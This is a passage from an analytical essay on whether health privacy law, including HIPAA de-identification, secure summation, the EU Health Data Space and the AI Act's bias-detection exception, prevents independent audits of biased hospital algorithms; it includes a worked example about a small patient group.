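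The auditor can reduce this risk by first asking each hospital for a count of every race code it uses, including blanks. An unusually large "Other" category at Cedar would be a warning. Secure summation would hide that warning, so the hospitals would have to reveal some of their own figures. The hospitals could also have staff compare a sample of records with patients' own answers, but the auditor would have to trust the result.

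A hospital can also decline to take part or leave out some of its records. If hospitals that expect poor results stay away, the combined total will make the algorithm look better than it is. Secure summation makes this harder to detect too, because the auditor cannot look for a hospital whose figures seem too good.

Keeping records in place also does not protect patients if a model trained on those records is exported. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Knolle and colleagues point out that federated learning gives no protection against membership inference, because the attack targets the finished model. A federated audit that returns totals does not create a model that could be attacked this way. But a researcher who trained a model on a secure platform and exported it could expose patients in the training data, and a reviewer looking for small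 counts would probably miss the risk.

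## Does protecting privacy prevent fairness research?

A researcher who cannot get a hospital's records may conclude that privacy law shields biased algorithms from scrutiny. The full argument has five steps:

1. An independent audit needs individual records that show each patient's group, score and outcome.
2. De-identification removes or distorts those data.
3. The other lawful routes to the records are impractical for outsiders.
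4. The privacy rules therefore block independent audits.
5. Undetected bias does more harm than a loss of privacy would, so the rules should be looser.

Seastedt and colleagues come closest to defending the whole argument, though they write about medical AI in general. The argument's first three steps are partly true, but the fourth does not follow from them. Whether the fifth holds depends on who bears each harm and what the alternatives are.

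### Individual records or totals

The 2019 care-management audit is good evidence for step 1, because the researchers needed individual records to find both the disparity and its cause.

But if hospitals run the audit code and return counts, an outsider can detect a gap without seeing any records. Andrus and Villeneuve add in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that small-scale data collection and qualitative research can also reveal unequal treatment. For example, interviews with patients whom an alert missed might uncover a problem that nobody had thought to count.

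However, totals can hide recording errors and records that a hospital has left out. Seastedt and colleagues expect federated learning to make bias harder to detect, because each team sees only its own data. This applies less to an audit, which only requires an agreed calculation. Step 1 is therefore too strong a claim about detecting a gap, but it holds for explaining one, or for auditing a hospital whose figures the auditor does not trust.

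### What de-identification removes

Safe Harbor removes the hours and neighbourhoods that the sepsis audit needed, and an expert may remove race from the records of small groups. Xu and Zhang showed that anonymising hospital records can hide real gaps between groups or make gaps appear where none exist.

However, Safe Harbor lets a hospital publish race, sex, scores and outcomes, and the SOFA-2 audit found differences by age in de-identified records. Much of the damage to research on small groups also comes from thresholds that publishers choose themselves. Step 2 is true of audits of timing, neighbourhoods or small groups, but mostly false of simple comparisons between large groups.

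Jiang and colleagues argue that de-identification cannot provide the privacy it is meant to provide. They call it a paradox that the medical content that makes a doctor's note useful also gives clues to the patient's identity. They quote the legal scholar Ohm, who wrote that data can be "either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both".

This argument is persuasive about perfect anonymity, which HIPAA has never required, but it is weaker as an objection to every de-identified file. A table of race, score and outcome contains far fewer clues to a patient's identity than a clinical note does, so it can be useful to an auditor and still carry little risk of re-identification.

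### Refusals that HIPAA allows

The delays in the heart-attack project and the price of Medicare's research environment support step 3. But researchers have studied millions of patients under waivers, and a hospital can share a limited data set without a board's approval.

All of these routes require the data holder's agreement, and a hospital that suspects its algorithm is biased has reasons to refuse. Step 3 is therefore true where an independent audit matters most. But the obstacle is the hospital's refusal, which HIPAA permits but does not require, so step 4 does not follow.

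If Congress repealed the Privacy Rule, a hospital could give an auditor complete records, but it could also still refuse. Its contracts with vendors would still apply, and the repeal would not fill in missing data on race.

A defender of step 4 could reply that repeal would remove the penalties that make hospital lawyers cautious. That would help auditors only at hospitals that are willing but nervous, not at those that do not want an audit. There seem to be no good figures on how many refusals are of each kind.

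### Federal agencies without demographic data

Privacy law obstructs fairness research more directly in the federal government. In 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes served different groups equitably. *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that 21 of the 25 agencies that filed plans named a lack of demographic data as a substantial barrier.

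They trace the problem mainly to two laws. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to collect only the personal information they need and restricts linking it. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 requires them to seek approval before asking the public new questions. Neither law is part of HIPAA, so the 21 agencies' problem is not evidence that HIPAA blocks audits of hospital algorithms.

Agencies still collected some data on race, but the restrictions made part of it worse. As late as 2022, the Department of Agriculture had staff judge people's race by appearance when the information was missing.

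Gupta and colleagues want to reconcile privacy rules with the need to measure disparities. They argue that an agency cannot serve people equitably without knowing whom it serves, so demographic data can count as part of the minimum it needs. HIPAA's minimum necessary rule already allows the same reasoning.

They also propose separating the unit that measures bias from the unit that runs the programme. For example, the Treasury's tax analysts could receive census data on race, while the staff who audit taxpayers could not.

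### Weighing bias against lost privacy

For step 5, the strongest evidence of harm from bias is again the 2019 audit, which found that removing the disparity would have more than doubled the Black share of automatically selected patients. As for the risk to privacy, Seastedt and colleagues found no US news report of anyone re-identified from health data.

They argue that the risk will never be zero, so society should agree on an acceptable level and allow sharing below it. They also fear that tighter limits would most harm people who are already underrepresented in medical data. They report that even within the United States, 70% of the data come from three wealthy states. They expect stricter rules to exclude poorer countries too, but acknowledge that no data directly support this prediction.

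Jiang and colleagues reply that the question of which risk is acceptable cannot be settled by statistics. They argue that for a patient with a rare illness or a marginalised identity, even a small chance of exposure is a serious breach of trust. They add that patients often do not know they could be identified, so others accept the risk for them.

Andrus and Villeneuve describe harms that can occur even if nobody re-identifies a record. For example, an organisation may collect demographic data for one purpose and use them for another. In 2019, the US government built a tool called PATTERN, trained partly on demographic data, to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. A year later, the Bureau of Prisons was using it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic.

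People may also stop sharing information. Far fewer Grindr users disclosed their HIV status on the dating app after news that it had passed this information to analytics firms. If hospital patients reacted the same way, doctors would know less about them and auditors would have worse data.

A third harm is that whoever holds the data can decide what counts as fair, then adjust an algorithm until it passes. This harm is a reason for independent audits, because an outsider can choose a different test. Andrus and Villeneuve do not oppose all use of demographic data. Most of their examples come from technology companies and criminal justice, where people have less reason to expect confidentiality than in a hospital.

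### Proposals for changing the rules

Seastedt and colleagues propose sharing data more widely while heavily penalizing anyone who tries to re-identify patients. The penalties should deter researchers and companies with a reputation to lose, but they would do less to stop people who re-identify patients in secret.

Jiang and colleagues offer no complete solution, but they propose stricter access for riskier data, with careful vetting and regular reviews for the riskiest. They would tell patients when and how others use their records, and require data holders to check before sharing that the scientific value justifies the risk. A bias audit with a clear question should pass this check more easily than a bulk sale of doctors' notes.

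In Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, proposes that researchers stop relying on de-identification and keep records confidential in the same way as records used for care. Patients accept that a doctor sends their full record to a physical therapist, so Shah thinks they should also accept research that could improve their care later. Shah adds that people who want to benefit from other patients' data have a duty to share their own.

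Shah also objects to the present system because research hospitals spend millions of dollars a year on de-identification, and companies can then buy and sell the de-identified data freely. The article wrongly presents de-identification as a condition of all research use, although waivers, patient authorisation and limited data sets already allow part of what Shah wants.

The comparison with a physical therapist is imperfect because an auditor may never meet the patient and may not have a licence, which a therapist can lose for gossiping. Shah's plan would need to put a similar duty of confidentiality on auditors.

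| Proposal | What an outside auditor would gain | What could still stop the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Seastedt and colleagues: agree on an acceptable risk and punish re-identification | More open files | Too little detail on small groups |
| Jiang and colleagues: match access to risk | Detailed records after vetting | The hospital's refusal |
| Shah: keep full records confidential | Exact times and addresses | The hospital's refusal |
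| Gupta and colleagues: let agencies collect and link demographic data | Better government data on race | No change to hospital records |

None of these proposals would make an unwilling hospital share its records.

### A group of 50 patients

Step 5 is hardest to judge when the patients who would gain most from an audit are also the easiest to identify. Suppose 50 American Indian patients at a hospital became seriously ill last year, and the hospital's algorithm missed 20 of them (40%), compared with 20% of other seriously ill patients. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%, entirely above 20%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If another 50 became seriously ill each year, a repair that cut their miss rate to 20% would let the algorithm catch 10 more of them.

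Suppose also that each of the 50 has a unique combination of age, sex and race in the region.

| How the auditor gets the data | Could the audit find the gap? | Who could try to identify the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Public file with race | Yes | Anyone, now or later |
| Public file without race | No | Anyone, with more difficulty |
| Secure platform or limited data set | Yes | Approved researchers, whose contract forbids it |
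| Auditor's code, run by the hospital | Yes | Nobody outside the hospital |

If the only choices were either publishing a file that includes race or having no audit, step 5 might well be right. If one in five of the extra patients avoided a serious hospital stay, the repair would prevent two stays a year. If the public file exposed 4% of the 50 patients, two people would lose their privacy. Many people would accept that trade, though someone whose employer learned of their HIV diagnosis might not.

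But an auditor could find the same gap with much less exposure of patient data by using a secure platform, a limited data set or code run by the hospital. The harm from bias is therefore a reason to require one of these options, but a poor reason to relax the rules for public files.

In the example, the people who bear the risk also differ from the people who benefit. Some of the 50 patients will have died or moved away, and the repair helps those who fall ill later.

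Publishing the result carries another risk, which no secure platform can remove. Readers might blame American Indian patients for the gap, for instance by assuming that they neglect their health. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that analysts can attribute a disparity to a group's nature or behaviour when the cause is how others treat the group.

### Who may consent for a group

A patient who signs a HIPAA authorisation gives permission only for their own records. If 45 patients in a group of 50 sign and the auditor publishes the group's missed-case rate, the result also affects the five who refused. But if every patient could veto publication, one person could prevent the other 49 from getting a better algorithm.

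HIPAA has no procedure for asking the group, and the privacy risk that a review board considers is the risk to individuals.

Surveys suggest that many patients would agree to share their data under certain conditions. Seastedt and colleagues cite a study in which most patients were comfortable sharing their information with their own institution but not with companies. Women and younger patients wanted more control, and 70% of patients wanted to receive the results of studies that used their data. *Developing a Data Trust Model (Not Only) for Sleep Research* concludes from its own survey and others that patients' unwillingness is not holding such research back. It therefore argues that laws bypassing consent are unnecessary and that the obstacle is the lack of a simple process that fits into routine care.

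Patients' general willingness to share data is weak evidence that they consent to a particular audit, and a majority's approval doesn't show that a small group approves. If 900 of 1,000 patients approved of a study, all 50 American Indian patients could be among the 100 who did not.

Unlike most patient groups, tribes have governments that can speak for their members. Andrus and Villeneuve describe Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern the collection, access and use of their data. Some tribes that ran their own data collection rejected outside standards of membership such as "blood quantum", which measures a person's share of Native ancestry. Using a different definition of membership in a bias audit could change who is counted in the group and therefore the measured gap.

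A tribe's approval would still not be enough for the 50 patients, because a hospital's "American Indian" category can include members of several tribes and people enrolled in none.

Groups without a government of their own could use a data trust, in which an independent trustee manages members' data, or a cooperative, in which members pool their data for mutual benefit. Either could give members a say in which measure of fairness an audit uses. But Andrus and Villeneuve warn that payments might draw poorer people into giving up more privacy, and that members' data can reveal things about people who never joined. They also think such bodies are unlikely to form unless outside pressure makes organisations handle demographic data responsibly.

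The hospital should at least consult representatives of the 50 patients on the audit's question, its measure of fairness and the wording of its results. It is harder to decide whether the representatives should be able to stop the audit, because stopping it would leave future patients with the biased algorithm.

### The EU's duty to share health data

A law can protect privacy and require access at the same time. The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space requires hospitals and other holders of health data to make it available for approved research. *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space* calls this duty one of the law's cornerstones.

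The regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025, but researchers cannot use most of it yet. According to *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis*, the system for research access starts in March 2029, and genetic data follow in March 2031.

An auditor will apply to a national health data access body. The permitted purposes include the "testing and evaluation of algorithms", so a bias audit should qualify if the auditor has suitable expertise and needs the data requested. Without extensions, access can normally take up to eight months: three for the body to decide, three for the hospital to supply the data, and two for the body to make the data available.

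The auditor will work on a secure platform and must publish the results, normally within 18 months of finishing. The duty to publish makes it harder for a hospital to suppress an unwelcome finding.

| | HIPAA | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|
| Must a hospital share data with an approved outside auditor? | No | Yes, with some exceptions |
| Can patients opt out of research use? | No general right | Yes, without giving a reason |
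| Is re-identification forbidden? | For users of limited data sets, but not for everyone who downloads a de-identified file | Yes, for all users |
| Can researchers take individual records away? | Yes, by some routes | Only if the data are no longer personal |

The regulation also protects groups. Users must not rely on the data to make decisions that harm a group, such as offering its members worse insurance. Access bodies must cooperate with patients' representatives, but groups cannot vote on particular studies.

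The regulation still leaves several gaps for auditors. It generally exempts the smallest organisations. An access body must refuse a request that poses a serious risk to trade secrets if it cannot manage that risk in another way, and a vendor might use this rule to protect its algorithm's scores. The regulation does not require hospitals to start recording race. Opt-outs could also bias a sample, although countries may let some publicly commissioned research include patients who opted out.

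### The EU's rule on sensitive data for bias detection

EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widens an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

The earlier exception covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them. The new Article 4a of the AI Act also covers providers of other AI systems and organisations that use AI, such as hospitals. They may process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The evidence that anonymisation distorts disparities could help a hospital show that it meets this condition.

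In January 2026, according to Mondaq, data protection authorities supported the aim of making the AI Act more practical but warned against weakening protection, and listed the bias-detection proposal among their concerns.

The exception allows bias checks but doesn't require them. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias, which the same law delayed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product laws, including the medical device rules.

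Article 4a gives little help to independent auditors. It covers only those who provide or use an AI system, and it forbids them to let other parties access the sensitive data. It is unclear whether a contractor working for a hospital counts as another party. The hospital must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so it may have to collect it again to check that the correction lasted. A university team that wants to audit a hospital against its wishes will probably need a permit under the European Health Data Space, which it cannot get until 2029.
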